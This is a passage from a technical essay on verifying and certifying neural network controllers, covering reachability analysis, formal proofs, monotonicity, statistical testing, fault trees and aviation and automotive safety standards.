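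The other five regions may still be safe, because interval arithmetic overestimates ranges. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. For the 30 good regions, the result is strong evidence of safety but not quite a proof. The project page, ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), promises a "validated safety certificate", but the margin for the polynomial's error is an estimate. Evans and Armellin fit a curve to the sizes of the polynomial's terms and extrapolate it to the next order. The true value can be above the fitted curve, and terms of still higher order also contribute to the error.

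The 92.2 per cent is also a share of the area, so it equals a probability only if all starting positions are equally likely. The study varies only the starting position, with a fixed starting velocity, exact sensors and working thrusters, so its result covers only one combination of component states in a fault tree.

An analyst could repeat the calculation for each combination of failures, or do fewer calculations by letting a doubtful component's output take any value in its physical range at every moment. If every trajectory is still safe, the result covers both the working and the failed component, because the correct output is one of the values in the range. This restores the worst-case argument even for a biform event, but wider ranges produce wider bounds, so fewer regions will pass.

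Overestimation is a serious obstacle even when nothing in the system has failed. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for verifying closed-loop systems, with four tools and 12 benchmark problems. In the cruise control problem, the car in front suddenly slows, and the tools have to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The tool CORA did so in about three seconds of computing time. It could not resolve a spacecraft docking problem that lasts only 40 seconds, because its bounds widened rapidly even though the simulated trajectories looked stable.

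That docking problem uses the same equations of orbital motion as Evans and Armellin's analysis, which allows up to four hours of flight. But the tasks differ in difficulty. The docking problem also varies the starting velocity and uses a network with wider layers, and CORA computes sets meant to enclose every trajectory without relying on an estimated margin.

Training a controller on sets of states can make it easier to verify. In a robot navigation problem from the same comparison, CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2.3 seconds but needed 412 seconds for a conventionally trained one. An engineer who wants this kind of evidence should therefore plan for it before training the network.

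### Safety without a time limit

A safety guarantee that covers five seconds is weak evidence that a two-hour drive will be safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by analysing the physics separately from the network. An engineer first defines a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. The engineer then proves that the envelope keeps the system safe indefinitely, using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that control continuous motion. From this proof, a program derives a condition on individual control decisions. If every output of the network meets the condition, the guarantee also holds when the network controls the system.

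Their main example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the maximum braking and T the longest time between two control decisions. The car can hold its speed until the next decision only if it could still stop closing the gap afterwards:

p > vT + v²/(2B)

In a simplified form of such a condition, the gap must exceed 11 metres with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a decision every 0.1 seconds. At 10.5 metres, the network has to brake. The verifier searches all states for one in which the network fails to brake when it must. It doesn't need to follow a trajectory, because the proof about the envelope already covers the motion.

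The v² in the condition is a practical problem because fast tools for neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, a procedure that splits the problem into linear pieces without losing any violations. It can list all the regions in which the network breaks the rule, and such a list defines "wrong output" exactly for a fault tree.

Checking the network alone is not enough; the evidence must also include a proof about how the controlled system moves. Teuber and colleagues note that several studies verified properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but later work found encounters in which those networks led to near mid-air collisions.

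The unlimited guarantee still depends on the model, which in the car example assumes that the car in front keeps its speed and that the brakes deliver B. The benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues allows the car in front to slow down but covers only five seconds, so neither result implies the other. To include weak brakes in a fault tree, the engineer has to repeat the proof with a smaller B. This takes human effort to find and prove a suitable envelope, whereas the Taylor method needs only equations and a smooth network.

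A barrier certificate is another way to remove the time limit. It is a function that is low in all starting states and high in all unsafe ones, with a level between them that no trajectory can cross. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks as certificates for monotone dynamical systems, in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later state. Some models of traffic and power grids have this property. Monotonicity lets the verifier divide the states into boxes and check only their extreme corners. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports certificates for a population model with 2,000 dimensions and a traffic model with 1,000. This scale is far beyond that of the networks in the closed-loop benchmarks. However, the method depends on the plant's own dynamics being monotone, and a neural controller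 can destroy that property.

### Monotonic in inputs, monotonic in failures

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. A fault tree is monotonic if an additional failure never returns a failed system to a working state. Neither property implies the other, but the two are related in the case of an alarm.

Let f(s, z) be the network's output, where s is a sensor reading and z stands for the other inputs. The alarm sounds if f(s, z) ≥ θ. Let t be the true value of the quantity that the sensor measures. If f is monotonic in s and the sensor reads too low, then s < t and

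f(s, z) ≤ f(t, z)

If the correct reading gives no alarm, the low reading gives none either. A low reading can therefore suppress the alarm but not cause it, while a high reading can cause the alarm but not suppress it. For the top event "no alarm when one is needed", the alarm's part of the tree is monotonic if the analyst orders the sensor's states as high, correct, low. For a false alarm, the order is reversed.

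Now take a network whose output dips, with θ = 0.5:

| Reading | Output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.4 | No |
| 7 | 0.9 | Yes |

A sensor that reads one unit too high suppresses the alarm if the true value is 5 and causes it if the true value is 6. "Sensor reads one unit too high" is therefore a biform event, and no ordering of the sensor's states works for both cases. A dip in the output from 0.9 to 0.6 would do no harm, because the output would stay above the threshold. Monotonicity in the input is thus sufficient, but not necessary, for errors to have a consistent direction.

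Engineers can build monotonicity into a network. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, a network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative and its activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted inputs, never decreases. For networks without this restriction, *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a check that uses a solver to find the smallest partial derivative over all permitted inputs. A differentiable function is monotonic in an input exactly when its partial derivative with respect to that input is never negative. For networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, finding the smallest derivative is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it exactly is impractical with, say, 1,000 such variables, but a solver that stops early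 can still give a lower bound on the derivative. A lower bound of zero or more proves that the network is monotonic in that input.

### Measuring where monotonicity fails

Derivatives do not help with discrete inputs, such as a brake that is either nominal or degraded. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022) therefore develops a mixed-integer method that also covers these inputs. The method was meant for a network that estimates the stopping distance of an aircraft with four brakes. The estimate should never decrease when another brake degrades or the runway turns from dry to wet.

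The method locates the parts of the input space where monotonicity fails and puts lower and upper bounds on their total volume. Suppose an analyst divides the input space into 100 equal boxes. The solver finds no violations in 90 of them, violations throughout two, and a mixture in eight, so monotonicity fails in between 2 and 10 per cent of the space. The analyst then halves each of the eight mixed boxes. If nine of the 16 halves are free of violations, two violate the property throughout, and five are still mixed, the range narrows to between 3 and 5.5 per cent.

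A region's volume does not give its probability, because a region with 3 per cent of the volume could contain a third of all landings or none. The region's location is more useful, because the designer can retrain the network there or let runtime assurance hand over to a conventional calculation.

Brakes are a revealing example because their state is both an input to the network and a basic event in the fault tree. Even a perfectly monotonic estimate can lead to a non-monotonic tree. Take the top event "the aircraft is going to overrun the runway and the crew gets no warning", with 1,500 metres of runway left:

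| Degraded brakes | True stopping distance | Estimate | Warning | Top event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,520 m | 1,490 m | No | Yes |
| Two | 1,700 m | 1,660 m | Yes | No |

The estimate rises after the second brake failure, as it should. The crew now gets a warning, so the top event no longer occurs. If the crew can still abandon the landing, the outcome really is better. The underestimate in the first row causes the reversal.

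Airbus (2022) treats overestimation as the safe direction of error for such a network. If the estimate is never below the true distance, and the sensors and the alarm work, every impending overrun triggers a warning and the top event cannot occur. A proof that the network overestimates is therefore more useful for this hazard than a proof that it is monotonic. However, the overestimation proof does not cover a sensor that reports a degraded brake as nominal, because an overestimate for healthy brakes may still be too short for degraded ones. Monotonicity helps with that error because it guarantees that the false report can only shorten the estimate.

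### How many trials without a failure?

The basic events also need probabilities, and most of those come from tests. Suppose that a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

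For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95 per cent means that a component with a higher failure probability would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests.

The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a common target for the worst failures in aviation, takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to last 4.7 billion hours in total.

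More modest targets are practical to test. Pai's allowance of one missed sign in 5,000 requires 15,000 approaches without a miss. This tests the whole component directly, so nobody has to assume that misses in successive images are independent. But a component with a true miss rate of one in 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate, has only a 47 per cent chance of passing, because the expected number of misses in 15,000 approaches is 0.75.

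A fault tree can reduce the number of trials needed if its events are independent. Suppose a hazard needs both A and B, each with a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If A and B are independent, the hazard's probability is their product, 10⁻⁹, and about 95,000 trials are enough to support each of the two probabilities. Without assuming independence, a tester must show that B is equally rare when A has occurred, which takes 95,000 trials in which A is present. In ordinary operation, A occurs once in about 32,000 trials, so the total is again three billion. Forcing A to occur reduces that total, but the results are valid only if the forced failures resemble the natural ones in everything that might affect B.

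The rule also assumes that the component does not change and that the trials represent actual use. Even then, 15,000 approaches do not test every condition equally. If one sign in 100 is seen in low sun, only about 150 approaches test the detector in that condition, and the bound for it is 2 per cent.

### Simulation and rare events

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time on 10,000 processors, three billion hours take 300 hours. The harder question is how closely the simulator resembles the world. Let TV be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Then

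P(failure in use) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + TV

If the simulator's probability for some lighting condition is off by 0.001, the total variation distance (TV) between simulated and real conditions is at least 0.001. A simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ then doesn't guarantee a failure probability close to 10⁻⁹ in use.

Evans and Armellin also object that random simulation tests only separate points and can miss edge cases between them, so they consider it unsuitable for safety verification. This is a good objection to treating a sample as a proof. However, a fault tree needs a probability, and a representative sample can bound the combined probability of all the untested failures, though not with the precision that 10⁻⁹ demands. Evans and Armellin use random simulation themselves in a second case, a flight from Earth to Mars, where 10,000 samples help set the acceptable arrival speed.

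Rare-event methods need fewer runs because they concentrate on situations in which failure is likely. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a chosen distribution R instead of the distribution P in actual use, and weights each failure to compensate:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)/R(x)

At the first of the two invented airports, one sign in 100 is seen in low sun, and the component fails to confirm 39 per cent of those signs. In 1,000 ordinary approaches, the tester would expect about four failures, with a standard error of about 50 per cent of the estimate. If half of the 1,000 approaches are instead simulated in low sun, the tester would expect about 195 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is still 0.0039 on average, but its standard error falls to about 6 per cent.

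This precision can mislead if the tester has overlooked another cause. Suppose the component also misses every sign with wet reflections, which affect one sign in 1,000. The true failure probability is then 0.0049. With half of the 1,000 approaches devoted to low sun, there is a 60 per cent chance that no wet sign appears in the test. The tester would then report 0.0039 with an unjustifiably small margin of error.

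Splitting estimates the probability of a failure that develops in stages. For example, the tester measures how often a car comes within 20 metres of an obstacle, restarts many runs from those states, measures how often they come within 10 metres, and continues until a collision. The stage probabilities are then multiplied, so nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁹. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage give a relative standard error of about 28 per cent, and ordinary simulation would need about 12 billion runs to match it. The method needs a measure of how close the system is to failure. If a network recognises an obstacle perfectly until one reflection makes it miss the obstacle, there is no warning to measure, and the early stages do little to help the tester find the failure.

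Verification can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose a proof covers 92.2 per cent of the starting states, weighted by how often they occur. Only the other 7.8 per cent can contribute to the failure probability. To show that this probability is below 10⁻⁴, the tester needs about 2,340 failure-free trials from the uncovered states, instead of 30,000 from all starting states. For 10⁻⁹ per trial, the number falls from three billion to 234 million, which is still too many for physical testing. The saving is valid only to the extent that the proof's model of the plant is accurate.

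## What do certification rules require, and where does a neural controller not fit?

Testing cannot confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for either ordinary software or a neural network. Civil aviation therefore assigns no failure rate to software, and regulators instead assess how carefully its developers worked. This approach assumes that people write the requirements and the code, but in a neural network a training procedure replaces much of that work.

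### Severity classes, probability targets and levels

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classify the ways an aircraft function can fail by the severity of the effects. For large aeroplanes, each class has a maximum average probability and a development assurance level, which applies to software and complex electronics:

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Level |
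|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or higher workload | 10⁻³ | D |

A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however improbable.

Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, the number of objectives developers must meet rises with the software level, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. From level C upwards, their tests must exercise all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this requirement is of little use for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.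 An auditor also cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

Fault trees are part of the safety assessment process in ARP4761A, the guideline that aircraft makers use to show they meet the probability targets. Engineers first list the failure conditions and their severity. They then draw fault trees for the proposed design and divide each target among the parts. Finally, they check the finished design against the targets.

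If the hazard for the neural controller with a monitor and a backup is in the hazardous class, its limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The recoded tree has the cut sets {silent or wrong, backup fails} and {wrong, monitor misses it}. If each cut set gets half of that limit and the network gives a wrong output once in 1,000 flight hours, the monitor may miss at most one wrong output in 20,000. If the network is silent or wrong once in 100 hours, the backup may fail in at most one takeover in 200,000. By the 3/n rule, confirming these figures requires 60,000 wrong outputs without a miss and 600,000 takeovers without a failure.

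### Levels from cut sets

The fault tree also helps assign the levels. ARP4754, the companion guideline on developing aircraft systems, uses functional failure sets. These correspond to minimal cut sets, but their members are development errors instead of hardware failures. If the members of a set are independent, not all of them need the full level. For a catastrophic condition, either one member needs level A or two need level B, and the others need at least level C. For a hazardous condition, either one member needs level B or two need level C, and the others need at least level D.

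In the example, the sets are {network, monitor} and {network, backup}. If the monitor and the backup are at level B, the network can be at level C or even D, unless an error in the network alone has effects that require a higher level.

This method cannot assign a level to the condition that a part is working. The prime implicant {W, M, ¬S} contains the network's wrong answer, the monitor's miss and the absence of an outage, and careful development does not apply to the absence of an outage. The coherent approximation deletes ¬S, which leaves W and M and so does not change the levels. For two errors that cancel, as in the lane-keeping system, the approximation gives the single-member sets {A} and {C}, so both parts need the full level. This is correct because either error alone takes the car out of its lane. The coherent approximation is therefore good enough for assigning levels, and its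 weaknesses matter only for the probabilities.

### Why a learned component may get both

Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a probability target for learned components. The level covers mistakes in development, such as mislabelled images. But even a carefully trained network gets some inputs wrong, and the fault tree must include how often this happens.

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, takes the same approach. If a safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. The applicant must also add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's error on its development data and its error on new data. For example, if the network may miss at most 10 per cent of signs per image and the gap could be 1.2 percentage points, its measured miss rate must be 8.8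 per cent or lower. EASA warns that such figures are averages and tells applicants to look for conditions in which errors are concentrated, which should reveal a detector's weakness in low sun. It also acknowledges that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is still difficult and needs more research.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting the new industry standard, describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But the slides also describe safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. A network with an accepted miss rate of 8.8 per cent is "correct" only in that it meets its requirement, so its misses still belong in the fault tree.

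Khlaaf would avoid component probabilities and recommends system-level frameworks such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. That standard sets how rigorously software must be developed according to the severity of the hazard and how much control the software has. An analyst who follows this advice has no failure probability for the network and has to treat it as failed in the fault tree. As with any unknown component, this is safe only if the tree is monotonic in the network's failure.

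### Aviation rules in late 2026

Aviation does not yet seem to have finished rules for learned components. EASA's Issue 02 is guidance for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. For now, EASA accepts only learned components with no level A or B parts, and it does not allow levels to be reduced among the parts inside a learned component. It does allow applicants to assign levels to the component as a whole. Bezzecchi and colleagues read these limits strictly, to mean that a learned component gets no credit for being part of a larger system. It is therefore unclear whether EASA would accept a level C network under a catastrophic hazard, even with a level A monitor.

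In June 2026, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. Both matter for neural controllers because Issue 02 covers neither.

Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. The specifications would initially limit how critical an AI system can be and would rule out continuous learning in safety-related systems, according to EASA's statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. An EASA (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference lists Proposed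 Issue 03 and the first proposal among the agency's recent work, but no second proposal or final rule.

The FAA started from individual projects instead. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap, the agency wants to use existing processes wherever they work, begin with low-criticality functions and approve only networks that no longer learn once in service. It settles new questions with each applicant in an "issue paper", which records how the applicant will show compliance.

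ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, is meant to become the common standard. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and only up to level C. For air traffic management, which has its own scales, the draft goes one step higher than EASA's Issue 02 accepts. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, though EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had earlier listed 31 December 2026. Both dates were provisional, and the committee still had to address about 1,800 comments from its first ballot.

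Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about the draft because it focuses on the development process rather than the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, and then to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. This evidence is more useful for a fault tree than a process audit, which produces no failure probability.

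The EU's AI Act affects aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the main EU aviation regulation so that aviation rules have to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's proposal responds to this. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both laws. The Council of the EU gave late technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. Under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest, or by 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

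### Road vehicles and industrial plants

Standards for cars and factories also separate random hardware failures from systematic errors, but they differ on learned parts:

| Standard | Fault trees | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (malfunctions in road vehicles) | Strongly recommends deductive methods, such as fault trees, at its two highest levels | No specific rules; treats software errors as systematic |
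| ISO 21448 (road-vehicle functions that are inadequate without a fault) | Uses safety analysis to find the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour | Covers, for example, a detector that performs poorly in low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Builds on the analyses in the two standards above | Written for them |
| IEC 61508 (industrial control) | Accepts fault trees for calculating hardware failure probabilities | Advises against using AI to correct faults at its three highest levels |
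| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | Builds on existing functional safety methods | Sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it |

Fink and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommend mathematical verification for high-risk systems. They also describe a procedure for turning safety goals into testable properties. A safety engineer states the goal, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a temperature range, and a specialist writes that limit as a formula for a verification tool.

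Fink and colleagues add that IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks for safety functions. A chemical plant can still use a network for everyday control and leave protection to separate, conventional equipment. Under IEC 61511, the analyst must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. To claim a lower rate, a company has to build the controller to the safety standard, and there is currently no accepted way to do that for a neural network.

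Car makers have more freedom than aircraft makers because ISO 26262 lets them split a requirement at the highest level, D, between two independent parts. One part can meet the full requirement while the other needs only ordinary quality management. A car could therefore combine a level D monitor with a network that has no safety level, whereas in aviation the network would need at least level C if the hazard were catastrophic. Both arrangements depend on the two parts being independent.

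### May an applicant claim credit for a failure that helps?

Industrial rules already reward some helpful failures. In IEC 61508, a failure is safe if it triggers the safety function unnecessarily, for example when a shut-off valve closes by itself. One way to comply limits the level a device may claim according to its safe failure fraction:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. Suppose a complex device has one undetected dangerous failure and three safe failures per ten million hours, and no others. Its fraction is 75 per cent, and without redundancy it can claim only the lowest level. If the number of safe failures rises to nine, the fraction becomes 90 per cent and the device can qualify for the next level, although its rate of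 dangerous failures has not changed. The credit for a higher fraction is limited, because the device must still meet a separate target for dangerous failures, and the fraction covers only hardware.

EASA's safety assessment provisions contain no rule on helpful failures, but its approach to learning makes credit for them hard to justify. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. An applicant who argued that a known bias in the network offsets a bias elsewhere would be relying on an error they were meant to correct.

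The demand for conservative estimates creates a subtler problem. Overestimating the probability of an ordinary failure is conservative, but overestimating that of a biform event can be unsafe because it can lower the calculated hazard probability. In the worked example with the backup, suppose the true outage probability is 0.001, but the applicant cautiously enters 0.3 in the exact formula. The calculated hazard probability is then 0.00073, although the true value is 0.00100. To claim credit for outages, the applicant would need evidence that they happen at least as often as stated, whereas a reliability test normally shows that failures happen at most as often as stated.

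Regulators therefore have good reason to require the coherent approximation for showing that a system meets its probability target. It gives no credit for helpful failures, in keeping with the no-miracles rule, and overestimating a component's failure probability can only raise the calculated probability of system failure. Designers still need the exact tree to compare designs, because the approximation can make a harmful change look like an improvement. For outages, the ordered states (correct, silent, wrong) can serve for both compliance and design if the applicant uses upper bounds for the probabilities of "silent or wrong" and "wrong".

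### Does a backup count if the network is often silent?

In aviation, the loss of a function is a failure condition with its own severity and target, so an outage can count against that target even when a backup makes it harmless. In Pai's braking example, a missing alert and a malfunctioning one each have a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A network that is silent 30 per cent of the time would exceed any such limit unless the backup provided the same function.

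EASA expects the system to detect inputs outside the conditions the network was designed for and to ensure safe operation when they occur. Its provisions on safety assessment do not limit how often such inputs may occur. According to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), safety monitors built with traditional techniques can reduce the criticality of AI elements. This supports counting the benefit of a monitor and backup but does not settle how to count a backup that runs a third of the time.

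IEC 61508 sets a different type of target depending on how often a safety function has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, the target is a probability of failure per demand. If it has to act more often, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. When demands are rare, engineers can find and repair a broken backup before anyone needs it. But if the network stops producing output every week, almost every dangerous failure of the backup will be followed by a demand before the next yearly test. The accident rate then approaches the backup's own failure rate, and yearly testing hardly reduces it.

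The same logic suggests that the applicant should assess a frequently used backup under a neural controller as part of normal operation, and test it in the conditions that cause the network's outages. Suppose that outages happen mostly in fog, and that the backup fails in 1 per cent of takeovers in fog instead of the 0.01 per cent assumed earlier. With an outage probability of 0.3, the hazard probability then rises from 0.00073 to about 0.0037. One advantage of frequent outages is that they quickly give the tester real takeovers to count.

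### How can a regulator approve an update?

A retrained network can be more accurate and still make the whole system more dangerous. Under current practice, the applicant analyses the effect of a change and repeats the affected parts of the approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that even moving the same network to different hardware requires such an analysis, and that an earlier certificate does not automatically remain valid. UN Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to have a process for judging whether a software update affects an approved system.

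EASA also wants applicants to decide before entry into service which data to record, and to set thresholds for judging whether the design assumptions still hold. Applicants can then put the service data into the original safety assessment to check whether the system still meets its targets. This check can reveal a faulty update only after passengers have flown with it.

None of these provisions settles how to compare two versions of a network. An average accuracy is not enough, as an invented test on 10,000 recorded images shows:

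| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, also wrong in the other version | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong answers, correct in the other version | 120 | 70 |
| All wrong answers | 230 | 180 |
| Wrong answers that the monitor misses | 23 | 46 |

The new network makes 22 per cent fewer errors than the old one, but twice as many get past the monitor. Engineers tuned the monitor to the old network, and it misses half of the 70 new errors, compared with a tenth of the others. A regulator should therefore ask the applicant to list the errors that the update introduces separately from those it removes, and to measure the monitor again on the new errors. If the controller's outputs change what the camera sees next, recorded images are not enough, and the applicant also needs paired runs in a simulator.

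Lee and colleagues propose reusable safety arguments for systems that keep changing, linked to measurements that engineers repeat after changes. They also discuss arguments that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, and observe that the older system may never have been formally certified. The comparison has a firmer basis for a certified aircraft function, because the old version has already met a target. But the argument applies only to the situations compared. A series of updates can also erode a safety margin if each update is allowed to be slightly worse, within measurement error. Comparing every version with the original target as well as with its predecessor would prevent this erosion.

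### How can an applicant show that network and monitor are independent?

Aviation practice distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functions are independent if they follow different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement cannot cause an error in both. Items are independent if their designs differ, so that they are unlikely to contain the same design error. With learned components, training data is another source of shared error. If two teams train different networks on the same images, and none of those images show fog, both networks could fail in fog.

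EASA's provisions address this directly. If an applicant duplicates a function to improve reliability, EASA expects particular care, for example a check that items which should be independent have uncorrelated errors. It does not specify how small the correlation must be or how large the test. For two parts that each fail with probability p, a correlation of ρ gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

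With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.09, both parts fail together about once in 1,000 inputs, ten times as often as independent parts would. With p = 0.001, the same correlation makes joint failures about 90 times as common as they would be if the parts were independent. A correlation that most statisticians would call weak can remove most of the benefit of redundancy, and the effect grows as the parts become more reliable.

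Small tests can't reliably detect correlated failures. If two components each fail with probability p = 0.01, a tester who runs 1,000 inputs expects about one joint failure when the correlation is 0.09 and 0.1 when the failures are independent. A test of this size with no joint failures is therefore weak evidence of independence.

ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures when a manufacturer splits a safety requirement between parts. For hardware, IEC 61508 includes a method that assumes a fraction β of each part's failures affects both parts, with β up to about 10 per cent for sensors. Using these values for a learned component would be risky. In the earlier example with low sun, the monitor missed 45 per cent of the network's errors, mainly because the same light disturbed both.

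Measuring the monitor's miss rate on the network's actual errors avoids the question of independence but takes a lot of data. The earlier allocation required 60,000 wrong outputs without a miss. If the network errs on one input in 100, collecting that many takes six million inputs, each with a known correct answer. A monitor that uses a different sensor and a conventional algorithm shares fewer causes of error with the network, which makes a small miss rate more plausible. The miss rate still has to be measured, because fog can affect both a camera and a laser scanner.

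### What regulators have approved

The clearest aviation precedent is a small advisory network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it because its criticality is low (level D) and the pilot always makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on a method for showing compliance. The FAA recorded this method in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. Cofer, one of the three authors, works for Collins, so this is the applicant's own account.

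The agreement covers only how to demonstrate compliance for one function, not for neural controllers in general. That function also avoids most of the problems above. The network does not steer the aircraft, and its outputs have an effect only if a pilot decides to act on them. Because a conventional algorithm already does the same job, engineers can calculate a reference answer for as many test inputs as they like, which they could not do for camera images of a taxiway.

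In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year, for applications from several manufacturers. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no such approvals, though it summarizes policy rather than listing certificates. There seems to be no public approval of a neural network that controls a civil aircraft without a pilot's decision.

For cars, authorities approve a driving function as a whole. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives in motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour, under UN Regulation 157. The regulation combines track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis, which can use fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA. Such an approval can cover learned perception without giving the network its own level or failure probability.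 It shows that an authority accepted the complete system within its speed and road limits, and an engineer cannot transfer it to the same network in another vehicle.
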